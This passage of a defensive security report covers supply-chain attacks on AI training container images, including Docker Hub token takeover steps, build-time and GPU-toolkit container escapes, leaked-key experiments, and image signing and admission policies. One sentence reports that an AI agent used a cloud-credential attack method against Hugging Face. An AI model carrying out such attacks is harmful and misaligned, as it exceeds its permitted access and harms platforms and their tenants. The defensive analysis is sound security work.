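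Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, but the images stayed on Docker Hub for another two and a half hours. The Vanguard USA, citing the security company Wiz, reports about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. This figure covers only the Python package, and automated downloads probably inflate it, as they do Docker Hub's pull counts. Within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense.

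LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack and changed its signing method in November. LiteLLM's real pipeline signed the malicious release, so a user who checked the signature would probably have accepted the image.

### A flaw in Docker Hub's access tokens

The attackers in the Trivy and LiteLLM cases had to steal credentials before they could publish anything. Until 30 September 2026, a flaw in Docker Hub could have given an attacker a working token for somebody else's account without any theft. SC Media (2026) reports how the flaw, CVE-2026-105445, could have worked:

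1. The attacker opens a Docker Hub account and creates a personal access token, a password substitute for programs.
2. The attacker converts the account into an organisation and names the victim as its owner, which does not require the victim's consent.
3. Docker Hub reassigns the existing token to the new owner without changing its secret value.
4. The attacker, who still knows that value, logs in with the token as the victim.

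The attacker could then use the token to pull, push or delete images in the victim's repositories and in those of any organisation the victim had access to. The permissions depended on how the attacker had set up the token and on the victim's rights. The attacker could not use it to log in to the website or change the victim's password. An attacker who targeted a maintainer of a popular framework image could have replaced that image for every team that pulled it by tag.

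Docker fixed the flaw within four hours of receiving the report, deactivated the transferred tokens and notified the affected users. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. A malicious push would have looked like the victim's own activity, as in the Trivy attack, so Docker could not have ruled out exploitation from the pushes alone. But an attacker would also have had to convert an account, and Docker presumably has records of conversions it could check. It is unclear how long the flaw existed.

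### Copies and stolen credentials in internal registries

None of the attacks described here is a confirmed implant in a training organisation's internal registry, the technique that MITRE lists as T1525. However, many organisations keep an internal mirror that copies public images, including any malicious ones. A mirror that copied Trivy's "latest" image on the evening of 22 March could have kept supplying it after Aqua deleted the original. Docker therefore advised users to search their mirrors and caches for the malicious digests.

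The Trivy malware also stole the credentials an attacker would need for a deliberate implant. According to Aqua Security, its targets included the file where Docker often stores registry logins and the equivalent file for Kaniko, a tool that builds images inside a Kubernetes cluster. If the team in the first section had scanned "trainer:v7" with a malicious version of Trivy, the attackers could have obtained the pipeline's credential for pushing to the internal registry. They could then have replaced the image from the pipeline's usual account at any time until the team changed the credential. Docker told affected users to change all such credentials, but did not report any case of an attacker using one to overwrite a victim's internal image.

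## Demonstrations and decoy experiments by researchers

Researchers have twice gained enough access to overwrite images in the internal registry of a large AI platform. They have also shown how a malicious image can take over the GPU machine that runs it, and how quickly strangers find and use credentials in a published image. Most of the demonstrations come from companies that sell security products or services.

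### Overwriting images on AI platforms

In 2019 Rhino Security Labs, a company that tests its clients' defences, released a tool that helps plant backdoors in container images stored on Amazon's cloud. MITRE based its description of T1525 on this work. The tool is for an attacker who has already broken into a machine or account with access to the victim's images. It relies on that account's permissions, so Amazon had no flaw to fix. The work does not show how an outsider would get permission to push images.

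In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz demonstrated two attacks that began with an ordinary customer account. The first was at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and run applications built on them. Its Spaces service takes a Dockerfile from a user, builds the image and runs it. The researchers first submitted a Dockerfile whose start command ran their own code, but the running container was too isolated to be of much use, so they ran code during the build instead. The build environment was connected to an internal registry that also stored other customers' images. Nothing limited a build to its own images, so the researchers could download and overwrite every image in the registry.

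Builds normally connect to a registry to store their results. The mistake was to let one customer's build change everyone's images. A private training team could make the same mistake, and a malicious base image could exploit it. The RUN instructions in a Dockerfile use programs from the base image, so hostile code in the base can run during the build. If the internal registry accepted pushes without a login, that code could replace unrelated images.

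Wiz recommends requiring a login even for internal registries and limiting access to them. Hugging Face said that it had fixed all the problems, according to The Hacker News' *AI-as-a-Service Providers* (2024). The researchers do not describe replacing a customer's image or say whether anyone looked for signs of earlier abuse. A replacement might not have run, because Hugging Face's machines would have kept using the originals if they requested images by digest.

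Wiz's *SAPwned* describes the second case, at SAP AI Core, a cloud service on which companies train and run models. The researchers started as a customer with basic permissions. They could run their own program without exploiting a flaw because the service is designed to run customers' code. SAP's cluster blocked most of the program's network access and rejected most of the risky settings they tried, but it accepted two, one of which let them bypass the network restrictions. They then found an internal management service that required no login and revealed credentials for SAP's internal registry.

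With these credentials, an attacker could have changed the images behind SAP's service. The researchers also used the management service to become administrators of the whole cluster, where they found another key that allowed changes to SAP's images on Google's registry. They could read customers' stored secrets, including the Docker Hub login that their test account used to download images. If a customer had stored a login with push access, an attacker could have used it to replace that customer's images outside SAP's systems.

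SAP first tried to fix the problems on 16 February 2024, three weeks after the report, but within twelve days the researchers had bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP fixed everything by 15 May and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, confirmed that nobody had compromised customer data. This does not establish whether anyone had altered an image, and Wiz does not say whether SAP compared its images with trusted copies.

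These are the closest public demonstrations of T1525 in an AI setting, but both registries belonged to the platform, and the researchers did not put an implant in anyone's training job. In a fwd:cloudsec talk, *Push-Pull-Pwn* (2026), two of the researchers added a third case, at Microsoft's Azure Container Instances. They argued that a registry links otherwise isolated environments, so a badly configured registry can expose them all.

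### Attacking training jobs without touching the registry

An attacker with a stolen credential may find it easier to change something other than the image. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven scenarios that he and his colleagues at IBM X-Force Red have carried out in simulated attacks for clients. All seven require valid credentials, which attackers can find on file shares or in public code repositories, or obtain by phishing. Two of the scenarios have much the same result as replacing a container image, though none of the seven replaces one.

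In one scenario, the attacker finds a token for the company's source-code system and uses it to change a file that the training job runs. Training systems often fetch updated code automatically, so the company's system downloads the changed file and runs it on a cloud machine, where the attacker can look for credentials and training data. In the other, the attacker finds Amazon keys in a public GitHub account and uses them to add a malicious start-up script to a notebook machine. This works only if the keys grant full rights over SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service.

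If somebody used a stolen token to change "train.py" in the example team's repository, the pipeline would build the change into a new "trainer" image, push it from the usual account and record its digest. The image would be malicious even though nobody had broken into the registry. If the job fetched its code at start-up instead, the image would not change.

These attacks exploit stolen credentials and the normal functions of the software, so a vendor's patch would not stop them. They are good evidence of what works against real companies, because the team tested them on its clients' systems. But Hawkins does not say how many clients the team tested or how often it failed.

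### How a malicious image can take over a GPU machine

A container cannot normally use the GPUs of its host. It needs access to the devices and a set of driver libraries, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds both whenever a GPU container starts. As Wiz explains, the toolkit does this partway through the start-up process:

1. The container runtime, the program that creates containers, prepares a filesystem from the image.
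2. The toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights and adds the GPU devices and libraries to that filesystem.
3. The runtime applies the remaining restrictions that separate the container from the host.
4. The image's start command runs.

The toolkit needs high privileges because a container cannot give itself access to the host's hardware. So in step 2, a program with full control of the host handles files and settings that the image's author chose, before the container's restrictions are all in place. A small mistake in the toolkit can give that author control of the host.

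Researchers have found several mistakes in the toolkit. The table lists four, with version numbers from Wiz and, for the last one, from the Linux company Red Hat:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Last affected version | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checks a file in the image, which can change before the toolkit uses it | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The fix for CVE-2024-0132 is incomplete | not stated | 1.17.4 |
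| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged program accepts settings from the image | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Something can change between a check and its use | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132 to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a patch, version 1.16.2, on 26 September. If an attacker got a vulnerable machine to run their image, the image could read all the host's files and then take control of the machine. The patch could be bypassed. Trend Micro says in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* that its researchers discovered the bypass, while Wiz credits NVIDIA's security team. A cluster that promptly installed 1.16.2 therefore stayed exposed until it moved to 1.17.4.

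Control of the host matters most where several customers, or tenants, share the same machines. A malicious training image can read the data of the team that runs it, but if it takes over the host, it can also reach other tenants' models, datasets and credentials. Wiz found several vulnerable cloud providers, and in some cases the flaw let the researchers take over a Kubernetes cluster that many tenants shared. In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) name Replicate and DigitalOcean, whose security teams worked with the researchers on fixes. Wiz (2024) reports that Amazon announced that the flaw also affected its managed Kubernetes service and released patched versions.

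The flaw also affected gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly. It did not affect clusters that used the Container Device Interface, another way to give containers access to devices, because that interface bypasses the faulty code. Wiz advises platforms not to rely on containers alone to separate tenants and to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine for each tenant.

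CVE-2025-23266 was simpler to exploit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a three-line Dockerfile and one malicious file were enough to gain full control of the host. The researchers disclosed the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, with an option to disable the responsible feature on machines that could not be updated immediately. The malicious code runs in step 2, before the training script starts. Checking the start command can help against miners in TensorFlow containers, but an administrator who checked only that command would miss this attack.

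Wiz reports no real attacks that used these flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published the details.

The newest of the four, CVE-2026-24260, entered Red Hat's bug tracker on 1 July 2026 (*CVE-2026-24260 NVIDIA Container Toolkit*, 2026). An attacker could use it to run code and gain higher privileges, but it is unclear whether a malicious image alone could trigger it. As of mid-November 2026, OffSeq, a security company that tracks such flaws, knew of no exploitation. Its page listed no fixed version of the toolkit, although Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

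A flaw of this kind makes an implanted image much more dangerous. In the example attack on "trainer:v7", the intruder's program had only the training job's access. If the toolkit had been vulnerable, the program could have taken over every node where the job started.

Keeping the cluster off the public internet would not prevent this attack, because the image brings it into the cluster. Wiz lists access to an image repository among the likely routes of attack and advises first updating the machines that may run images from untrusted sources. But an implanted image comes from a source the team trusts, so this order could leave the team's own training nodes until last.

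### The ContainerBots experiment

Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published decoy images and recorded what strangers did with them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* describes the experiment, whose results came out in November 2026. Over four months, they put 300 copies of the official image of nginx, a web server, on eight public registries. Each copy contained decoy keys for Amazon's cloud (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers did not advertise the images.

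In the first round, the researchers put 100 images on Docker Hub. Strangers used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute, 93% within five minutes and all of them within 15. The median time to first use was 51 seconds, and the fastest was just under eight seconds. Docker Hub's pull counter lags five or six minutes behind downloads, so a publisher watching it would usually have noticed a download only after the key had been used.

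Hardly anyone ran the images. Each one would alert the researchers if someone built on it, ran it or opened a command line inside it. They received no alerts in the first round and three in the second, which covered the other 200 images. They concluded that automated programs, which they call ContainerBots, monitor Docker Hub's list of new images and download only the layers that probably hold credentials.

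AndreyEx's *Утечки ключей в Docker Hub*, a Russian summary of the experiment, reports more than 75,000 pulls, or about 250 per image. If so, there were about 25,000 pulls for every alert. The alerts may have missed a few runs, such as those on machines without internet access, but that would not explain such a large gap, which is strong evidence that pull counts do not measure the number of victims.

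The decoy results may understate how often malicious public images find users, because the decoys had names nobody would search for, such as "silverporgy/bait-tin-stack", and no tutorial recommended them. An image that imitates PyTorch and appears in a popular blog post might attract many more users. The bots seemed to prefer names that suggested valuable systems. On Docker Hub, images with names like "policyengine/classified-rule-store" received more than twice as many pulls per image as those with bland names.

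During the experiment, the AWS keys were used for more than 140,000 requests from over 5,000 internet addresses. Almost every bot first checked with AWS whether the key worked, and about half of the addresses made no further requests. The OpenAI keys were used a little after each upload, then not at all for weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody emptied one account in less than a day with 143 requests. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that whoever found the keys had sold them in the meantime. A team that leaks a key should therefore replace it even if two weeks pass without misuse.

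The researchers suggest that registries scan each upload for keys and warn the publisher if they find any. They also suggest that Docker Hub either require a login to see its list of new images or limit use of the list. Docker had acknowledged the report and was reviewing it when the researchers wrote the paper.

### From a leaked key to an implanted image

A leaked credential can lead to an implant if it has permission to push images. Suppose a researcher on the example team publishes a copy of the training image with a paper, and an older layer contains the team's cloud key. A bot will probably find the key within minutes. If the key can only read one dataset, the attacker gets that dataset, but if it can also push to the team's internal registry, the attacker can overwrite "trainer:v7" and gain lasting access to the cluster. Deleting the public image would not help, because the attacker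 would already have the key.

Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis did not test whether attackers would use a leaked key to replace a container image. Their decoy keys gave no access to a real organisation's systems, and Help Net Security does not report any attempt to push an image. A more direct experiment would plant a key to a decoy registry and record whether anyone replaced an image there. *Container Orchestration Honeypot* (2023) studied attacks on exposed Docker and Kubernetes services, but nobody seems to have published a similar test for leaked keys that allow pushing images.

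Other studies at least show that powerful credentials leak regularly. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images*, which counted 8,076 open private registries, also searched 337,171 images for secrets and found some in 8.5%. Most were private keys, many of which package installers had generated automatically, but 1,213 were AWS secrets. It is unknown how many of these could be used to push images.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* reports that the security company Truffle Security tested 10,616 complete AWS keys from public sources, including Docker images, and found that 88% still worked. These included 768 corporate keys with full administrator rights. Such a key would normally let an attacker replace any image in the account's Amazon registry. However, about nine in ten of the working keys appeared in public datasets on Hugging Face, so container images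 were probably a much smaller source.

An attacker who controls the build does not need a registry credential. The security company Flare found secrets from more than 100 organisations in Docker Hub images. In many cases these gave administrator access to cloud systems, private code repositories or build pipelines, according to eSecurity Planet's *Flare Finds 10,000 Docker Hub Images Exposing Sensitive Secrets*. An attacker with access to the pipeline could make it build and push a malicious image through its normal process, as happened to Trivy and LiteLLM.

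The work at Hugging Face and SAP proves that an outsider could once have overwritten images on a major AI platform. It cannot show how often attackers do this, because researchers choose promising targets and rarely publish their failures. Attackers do sometimes use methods that researchers have described. Trinh and Nguyen (2023) updated their article on Amazon's Kubernetes service to say that an AI agent had used the same method against Hugging Face in July 2026. That method relied on a machine's cloud credentials, not on an image registry.

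## Image signing: how it works and how much it is used

An intruder who can push to a registry can replace an image, and machines that pull from the registry without checking the image will run the replacement. With image signing, the publisher cryptographically signs the image's digest, and whoever downloads the image checks the signature before running it. An intruder who has only a stolen registry password can still upload a malicious image but cannot sign it as the publisher.

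### Signing the example training image

Signing uses a pair of matching keys. The team keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the result. Suppose that the team signs "trainer:v7" with Cosign, a widely used tool from the open-source project Sigstore:

1. The pipeline pushes the image. Its digest is sha256:5b0b…, shortened here.
2. Cosign writes the digest into a short text called the payload and signs the payload with the private key.
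3. Cosign uploads the payload and the signature to the registry as a small separate object, linked to the image.
4. Before a job runs, a verifier looks up the digest behind "trainer:v7" and fetches the signature stored for it.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the payload contains the same digest.
6. The node downloads the image by that digest.

In symbols, the calculation is roughly this:

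```text
payload   = { image: registry.lab.example/ml/trainer, digest: sha256:5b0b… }
signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(payload))

accept if Verify(public key, SHA-256(payload), signature) succeeds
      and the digest in the payload equals SHA-256(manifest)
```

One command signs the image and another verifies it:

```console
cosign sign   --key cosign.key registry.lab.example/ml/trainer@sha256:5b0b…
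cosign verify --key cosign.pub registry.lab.example/ml/trainer@sha256:5b0b…
```

The sample output in GitLab's *Verifying integrity of CNG images* shows a real payload, whose main part contains only a repository name, the manifest's digest and a label for the signature type.

Signing a 17 GB training image takes no more work than signing a 17 MB one, because the signer signs only the manifest, which lists each layer's hash in a short entry. Even with dozens of layers, the manifest is only a few kilobytes. Signing requires no extra hashing of the layers, since the build tool has already hashed them to write the manifest, and a node hashes each layer it downloads whether or not the image is signed. A cluster needs only the manifest and the signature to verify the image, so it can reject the image before downloading any layers.

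The hashes in the manifest extend the signature's protection to the whole image. An intruder who tampers with "trainer:v7" has a few options, and all of them fail:

- Change the training code but keep the manifest. The node hashes the downloaded layer, gets a different result from the one in the manifest, and rejects the layer.
- Change the manifest to match. The image then has a new digest, and the registry has no signature for it.
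- Attach the old signature to the new image. The payload still contains the old digest.
- Sign the new image with a different key. The signature fails against the team's public key.

Signature verification works only if the verifier and the node use the same digest. If they look up the tag separately, an intruder can point it to a different image between the two lookups. NVIDIA's *Security*, a page about AICR, the company's tool for deploying GPU clusters, therefore tells users to convert the tag to a digest first and verify that digest. The node checks the hashes during the download, so a signature does not protect the unpacked copy from someone who already controls the node.

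### Long-lived keys and keyless signing

The team in the example uses the same key for years. This is simple and needs no outside service, but the team has to keep the private key secret all that time and get the public key to everyone who verifies signatures. If the pipeline stores the private key next to its registry password, an intruder may steal both. A key-management service can sign without revealing the key, though an intruder who controls the pipeline can still use the service to sign images.

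Publishers often handle long-lived keys badly. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, checked signatures on Java packages in Maven Central and Python packages in PyPI. Only 72.9% of Maven's signatures from 2023 and 48.4% of PyPI's were valid. Problems with public keys, mostly missing, expired or revoked ones, caused over 99% of the failures. Some publishers had signed with a key that had already expired. Both registries used PGP, an older signing system, so the rates don't transfer to Cosign. But any long-lived key has to be distributed and eventually replaced.

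Sigstore's keyless signing avoids this by using a new key for each signature. For a team that builds on GitHub, it works like this:

1. GitHub gives the build job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the repository and the workflow (the file that defines the build).
2. Cosign creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
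3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. Cosign signs the payload with the temporary private key and then discards the key.
5. Cosign records the signature in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.

The certificate has usually expired by the time anyone verifies the image, so the verifier needs evidence that the signature was made during the few minutes when the certificate was valid. Rekor's original version includes a time in each entry, but version 2 does not, so NVIDIA configured its signing tool to allow version 2 only when a separate timestamp service is available.

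The log also lets a publisher find signatures that it never meant to make, but only if someone monitors the log. A private lab that does not want its repository names in a public log can run its own.

Keyless signing leaves no permanent key to steal, but it makes the accounts that control the pipeline more valuable to attackers. An intruder who can start the team's official workflow gets a genuine token from GitHub and a genuine certificate from Fulcio. The attackers in the October 2026 LiteLLM case had this kind of access.

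Notation, from the Notary Project, is the main alternative to Cosign. It uses more conventional certificates and also stores signatures in the registry.

### What a verifier must specify

Fulcio issues certificates to anyone who can log in with a supported provider, including an attacker with a new email account. A check that accepts any valid Sigstore signature would therefore accept the attacker's. Sigstore's *Verifying Signatures* gives two forms of the command. The user supplies either a public key or both an identity and its issuer, the service that vouched for the identity:

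```console
cosign verify \
  --certificate-identity "$WORKFLOW" \
  --certificate-oidc-issuer "$ISSUER" \
  registry.lab.example/ml/trainer@sha256:5b0b…
```

For the example team, WORKFLOW would be the full address of its build file on the main branch, and ISSUER would be the address of GitHub's token service. The verifier needs the issuer because another login provider might vouch for the same name after weaker checks.

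Checking for an exact identity can still let through signatures that should be rejected. GitHub lets one repository call a workflow that belongs to another, and the certificate then names the workflow that signed, whichever repository called it. NVIDIA warns about this in its instructions for AICR, because any repository can call the workflow that signs the AICR images. An attacker might call it from their own repository and get a certificate that names NVIDIA's workflow. NVIDIA therefore tells users to check the calling repository as well.

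The publisher of an image for several processor types can sign the image index, which lists one manifest per type, or the individual manifests. For AICR, NVIDIA attaches the build record to the index and the lists of software components to the manifests. A verifier who looks under the wrong digest finds nothing, even if the publisher signed the image.

### Provenance attestations and the SLSA levels

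A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what source somebody built an image. It refers to the image by digest, like an ordinary signature. Simplified and with invented values, one for the example might contain:

```text
image        sha256:5b0b…
source       lab/trainer, commit 9f3c…
workflow     build.yaml, main branch
built on     a machine hosted by GitHub
build run    1842
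```

With this record, the team can enforce a stricter rule than requiring its own signature. For example, it can require that its workflow built the image from the main branch. That rule would reject an image that a researcher built on a laptop and signed with the team's key. It would also stop an intruder who stole the key but could not run the pipeline. Some build tools also record the digest of the base image, which helps a team find the images it must rebuild after an attack on a base image.

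The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on such a record. Its build levels are cumulative:

| Build level | Main requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher provides provenance | Anyone who can alter the image can probably forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the provenance | Hostile code in a build step may be able to get at the signing secrets |
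| 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | An attacker with the right accounts can still start an official build |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. NVIDIA claims level 3 for AICR on its security page, but its other documentation says that AICR created its attestations inside the release job, not in an isolated workflow, and that the company was reconciling the claim with the way it builds the images. Hostile code running in such a job might be able to sign a false record. NVIDIA's instructions now name a separate signing workflow, so the company may have fixed this.

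Provenance also shows only what its fields record. GitHub's standard record lists the repository and commit that started the workflow. If an attacker edits the workflow to download code from a lookalike address in a later step, as in the Trivy attack, the record can still list the genuine repository. A reviewer would have to look at the commit itself to find the change.

### What a valid signature leaves open

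A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key or identity signed this exact digest, but the image can still be malicious. The example Dockerfile installs the newest PyTorch from PyPI. If that package or one of its dependencies contained a backdoor, the pipeline would build the backdoor into the image and sign the result. Debian would likewise have signed, in good faith, its images containing the XZ backdoor. If an attacker takes over the publisher's build system, that system signs the attacker's image too.

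A signature also does not show that an image is current. In GitLab's sample output, the user verifies version 16.9.0 in GitLab's public registry, but the repository name in the payload belongs to an internal development registry, and the signed part of the payload shown has no version tag. This lets a team copy a signed image and its signature to another registry without signing again. But an intruder with push access could point "trainer:v7" to a two-year-old image that the team had signed, with a known flaw, and the signature would still pass. Identifying the image by its digest in the job description would prevent this.

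A signature on a base image does not carry over to images built on it, because each new image has its own manifest. `docker build` also does not check Cosign signatures by default. The example team would have to verify NVIDIA's image, put the verified digest in the FROM line, and then sign its own image. An inspector could later compare the lowest layers of "trainer" with those in NVIDIA's signed manifest, but would have to check the start-up settings separately, since an added environment variable may leave every layer unchanged.

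### Docker Content Trust from launch to withdrawal

Docker's older signing system, Docker Content Trust, did sign tags, and it kept the signatures on a separate server running software called Notary. A publisher could sign "latest" and later push an unsigned image under the same tag. According to Docker's documentation, users who had enabled the system kept getting the signed image, while everyone else got the new one. An intruder who could push images but had no signing key therefore could not have changed which image the tag gave to users who had enabled the system.

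Few people used Docker Content Trust. It was off by default, and an ordinary pull never contacted the Notary server. In July 2025, ten years after the system's launch, Docker announced that it would retire it (Docker, 2025). The original Notary software was no longer maintained, and fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub pulls used Content Trust. Docker Hub handles over 20 billion pulls a month (Docker, 2025), so fewer than about 10 million of them used it.

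The withdrawal took place in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2025 | Docker announces the retirement, starting with its Official Images |
| 8 August 2025 | The oldest signing certificates for Official Images begin to expire |
| 14 and 15 July 2026 | Signing stops for four hours each day, as a warning to publishers |
| 10 and 12 August 2026 | Verification stops for four hours each day |
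| 8 December 2026 | Date set for the complete shutdown |

As the certificates expired, pulls of Official Images began to fail, but only for users who required signatures. Docker's software stored a certificate on first use and never refreshed it, so Docker could not practically replace the old ones, and its workaround was to turn off the signature check.

Docker recommends digests for repeatable downloads and Cosign or Notation for proof of who published an image. Docker cannot sign for other publishers, so an image with only a Content Trust signature will have no usable signature after Content Trust shuts down unless its publisher signs it again. Ping Identity, which sells login software, has already switched and tells customers in *Image Signature Verification* to use Cosign and verify by digest.

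The MITRE catalogue has been slower to adjust. In August 2026, MITRE's entry for malicious images, T1204.003, still recommended "a trust model such as Docker Content Trust". MITRE had last edited the entry on 24 October 2025, almost three months after Docker's first announcement. A team that followed this advice in August 2026 would have set up a system with four months left to run. The general recommendation to check signatures when an image runs is still sound, and a team can follow it with Cosign or Notation. (Version 20 may have changed the wording.)

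### Measured signing rates

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured how many publishers signed their work in 2023. They limited the study to packages with at least five versions, which left 91,719 of about a million Docker Hub repositories.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| Hugging Face | Changes to model repositories | 0.1% | 23.9% |
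| PyPI | Python package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Maven Central | Java package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |

These figures are out of date. The Docker Hub rate covers only Docker Content Trust, so it counted images signed only with Cosign, which has since become one of the recommended replacements, as unsigned. The 100% figure is also weak evidence of publishers' care, because Docker's tool prevented anyone from uploading a faulty signature.

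The signing rate on Docker Hub was already falling by 2023. Publishers signed 2.5% of the roughly 9.5 million tags from 2015 to 2023, but about 4% when the 5 million tags from 2023 are excluded. Only 0.05% of pulls used Content Trust, a much smaller share than that of signed tags, so most people who downloaded a signed image probably never checked the signature, though the two figures come from different years.

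On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million changes in 2023. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or one valid signature for every 6,800 changes. Each signature covers one change, not the finished model, which may combine signed and unsigned changes. Hugging Face does not publish its users' public keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues had to rely on the site's label to tell which signatures were valid. A container image's signature, like its digest, does not cover a model that the container downloads when it starts.

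Maven Central requires signatures, which explains its signing rate of 97.1%. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no clear rise in signing after the April 2019 breach of Docker Hub, when more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts. Nor did they find one after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a company's software updates. The rate on Docker Hub did rise in early 2020, after Docker changed its website to show more information about each tag. If this pattern holds, a Docker rule requiring signatures would increase image signing more than the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM will.

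### Which CUDA and framework images have signatures

NVIDIA states that it signs all of its own container images in the NGC Catalog. These include its CUDA images and its builds of PyTorch and TensorFlow, which users download from the registry nvcr.io. The example team can therefore check its base image before it builds. NVIDIA uses a long-lived key, publishes the public half in the catalogue, and says that standard open-source tools can verify the signatures. With Cosign, the general form of the command is:

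```console
cosign verify --key nvidia.pub nvcr.io/nvidia/cuda@sha256:…
```

If a signature has no entry in Rekor, the user also has to tell Cosign to skip the log check. Saving the key once and reusing it is safer than fetching it for each check, because an attacker who took over the catalogue's website could replace the key along with the image.

NVIDIA's statement does not cover other companies' images in the catalogue or NVIDIA's images on other registries. However, if a copy elsewhere has the same digest as the image on nvcr.io, the signature on nvcr.io also applies to the copy.

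According to the *NGC Catalog User Guide*, NVIDIA scans images for known vulnerabilities, leaked keys and problems in the settings, and rescans public images every 30 days. NVIDIA's signature shows that the company released the image, but the user has to trust NVIDIA's build process for the rest.

Few of NVIDIA's images seem to come with a verifiable record of that process. The AICR security page says the AICR images have keyless signatures, provenance and a list of components. NVIDIA's images for Network Operator and for GPU Operator, which sets up the GPU software on a Kubernetes cluster's nodes, have only signatures made with a long-lived key. A malicious version of GPU Operator would be especially dangerous because GPU Operator needs extensive rights on every GPU node. NVIDIA's AICR team has asked the developers of both operators to add the missing records.

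Verifying an image from the PyTorch or TensorFlow project, or from a cloud provider, requires that publisher's key or signing identity. NVIDIA's key cannot verify an image that another party published, even if the image contains CUDA. AWS's *Signature verification* explains how customers can verify images in Amazon's registry that they signed themselves, so it is not evidence that Amazon signs the framework images it offers. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service can check customers' signatures automatically before it runs a container.

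NVIDIA signs models separately from images, using a private key, and publishes each signature alongside the model. It has not yet signed every model in the NGC catalogue. A team that takes both its base image and a pretrained model from NGC therefore has to check them separately, and the model may be unsigned.

### Hardened images from Docker and Chainguard

Some companies sell or give away "hardened" images, which leave out software that most programs do not need. Docker launched its Docker Hardened Images in May 2025 and made them free on 17 December. By then it had hardened more than 1,000 images and Helm charts, which are packaged set-ups for Kubernetes. Docker says that each image comes with a full list of components, provenance at SLSA build level 3 and proof of authenticity, and that some are up to 95% smaller than ordinary images. It now recommends its hardened images to people who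 relied on Content Trust to check their base images.

Chainguard, which specialises in such images, offers one with PyTorch and CUDA. The company gives its size as 3.3 GB and claims it has "significantly fewer vulnerabilities" than traditional PyTorch containers. The size is hard to compare with the 17.25 GB median for training images, because the median is an uncompressed size and includes each project's own packages. To verify Chainguard's public images, a user specifies GitHub's token service as the issuer and Chainguard's release workflow as the identity.

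All these claims come from the vendors and are mainly about vulnerabilities, not malicious code. A small image does make an implant harder to hide, and the provenance, if accurate, is more than most framework images offer.

Both products suit finished services better than research. Chainguard's standard PyTorch image has no command shell, so a researcher who wants to work inside the container has to use the development version, which has one. In Chainguard's tutorial, the training container runs as root, the administrator account, so that it can save the model to a folder on the host. The team would also add its usual packages, and a hardened base image does not protect against a backdoor in any of them.

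## Admission policies: how they work and where they do not reach

A signature protects a cluster only if something checks it before the image runs. On Kubernetes, this check usually happens at admission, when the cluster accepts or refuses a request to run a workload. Kubernetes (2023) advises against verifying signatures by hand except for testing, and points production users to automated tools. An administrator writes an admission policy, such as a rule that every training image must come from the team's own pipeline, and a program called a policy engine applies it to each new Pod.

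### One training job from request to start

Suppose a researcher submits a job that names the image "registry.lab.example/ml/trainer:v7". The request goes to the API server, which handles all normal requests to create or change workloads. The API server checks who sent the request and whether that person may create Pods, then calls the policy engine through an admission webhook, a web address it contacts for a decision. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server first calls "mutating" webhooks, which can change the request, and after all changes are made, it calls "validating" webhooks, which can refuse the result. Kubernetes' built-in admission rules cannot check image signatures because, according to Kyverno's *Admission Controllers 101*, doing so involves fetching more information about the image.

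For the example job, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The engine asks the registry which digest "trainer:v7" points to, and gets sha256:5b0b….
2. It compares the image's name with the list of allowed registries.
3. It fetches the signature stored for that digest and checks who signed it.
4. It fetches the provenance attestation and checks which repository the image came from.
5. It replaces the tag in the Pod's description with the digest.
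6. The API server saves the changed description, and the Pod waits for a free node. If any check fails, the API server returns an error and creates no Pod.

In pseudocode, the team's policy could look like this:

```text
for each image in the Pod:
    digest = what the registry returns for the tag
    refuse unless the name starts with registry.lab.example/ml/
    refuse unless a signature on digest names
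        workflow   build.yaml on the main branch
        issuer     GitHub's token service
    refuse unless a provenance attestation on digest names
        source     lab/trainer
    replace the tag with digest
admit the Pod
```

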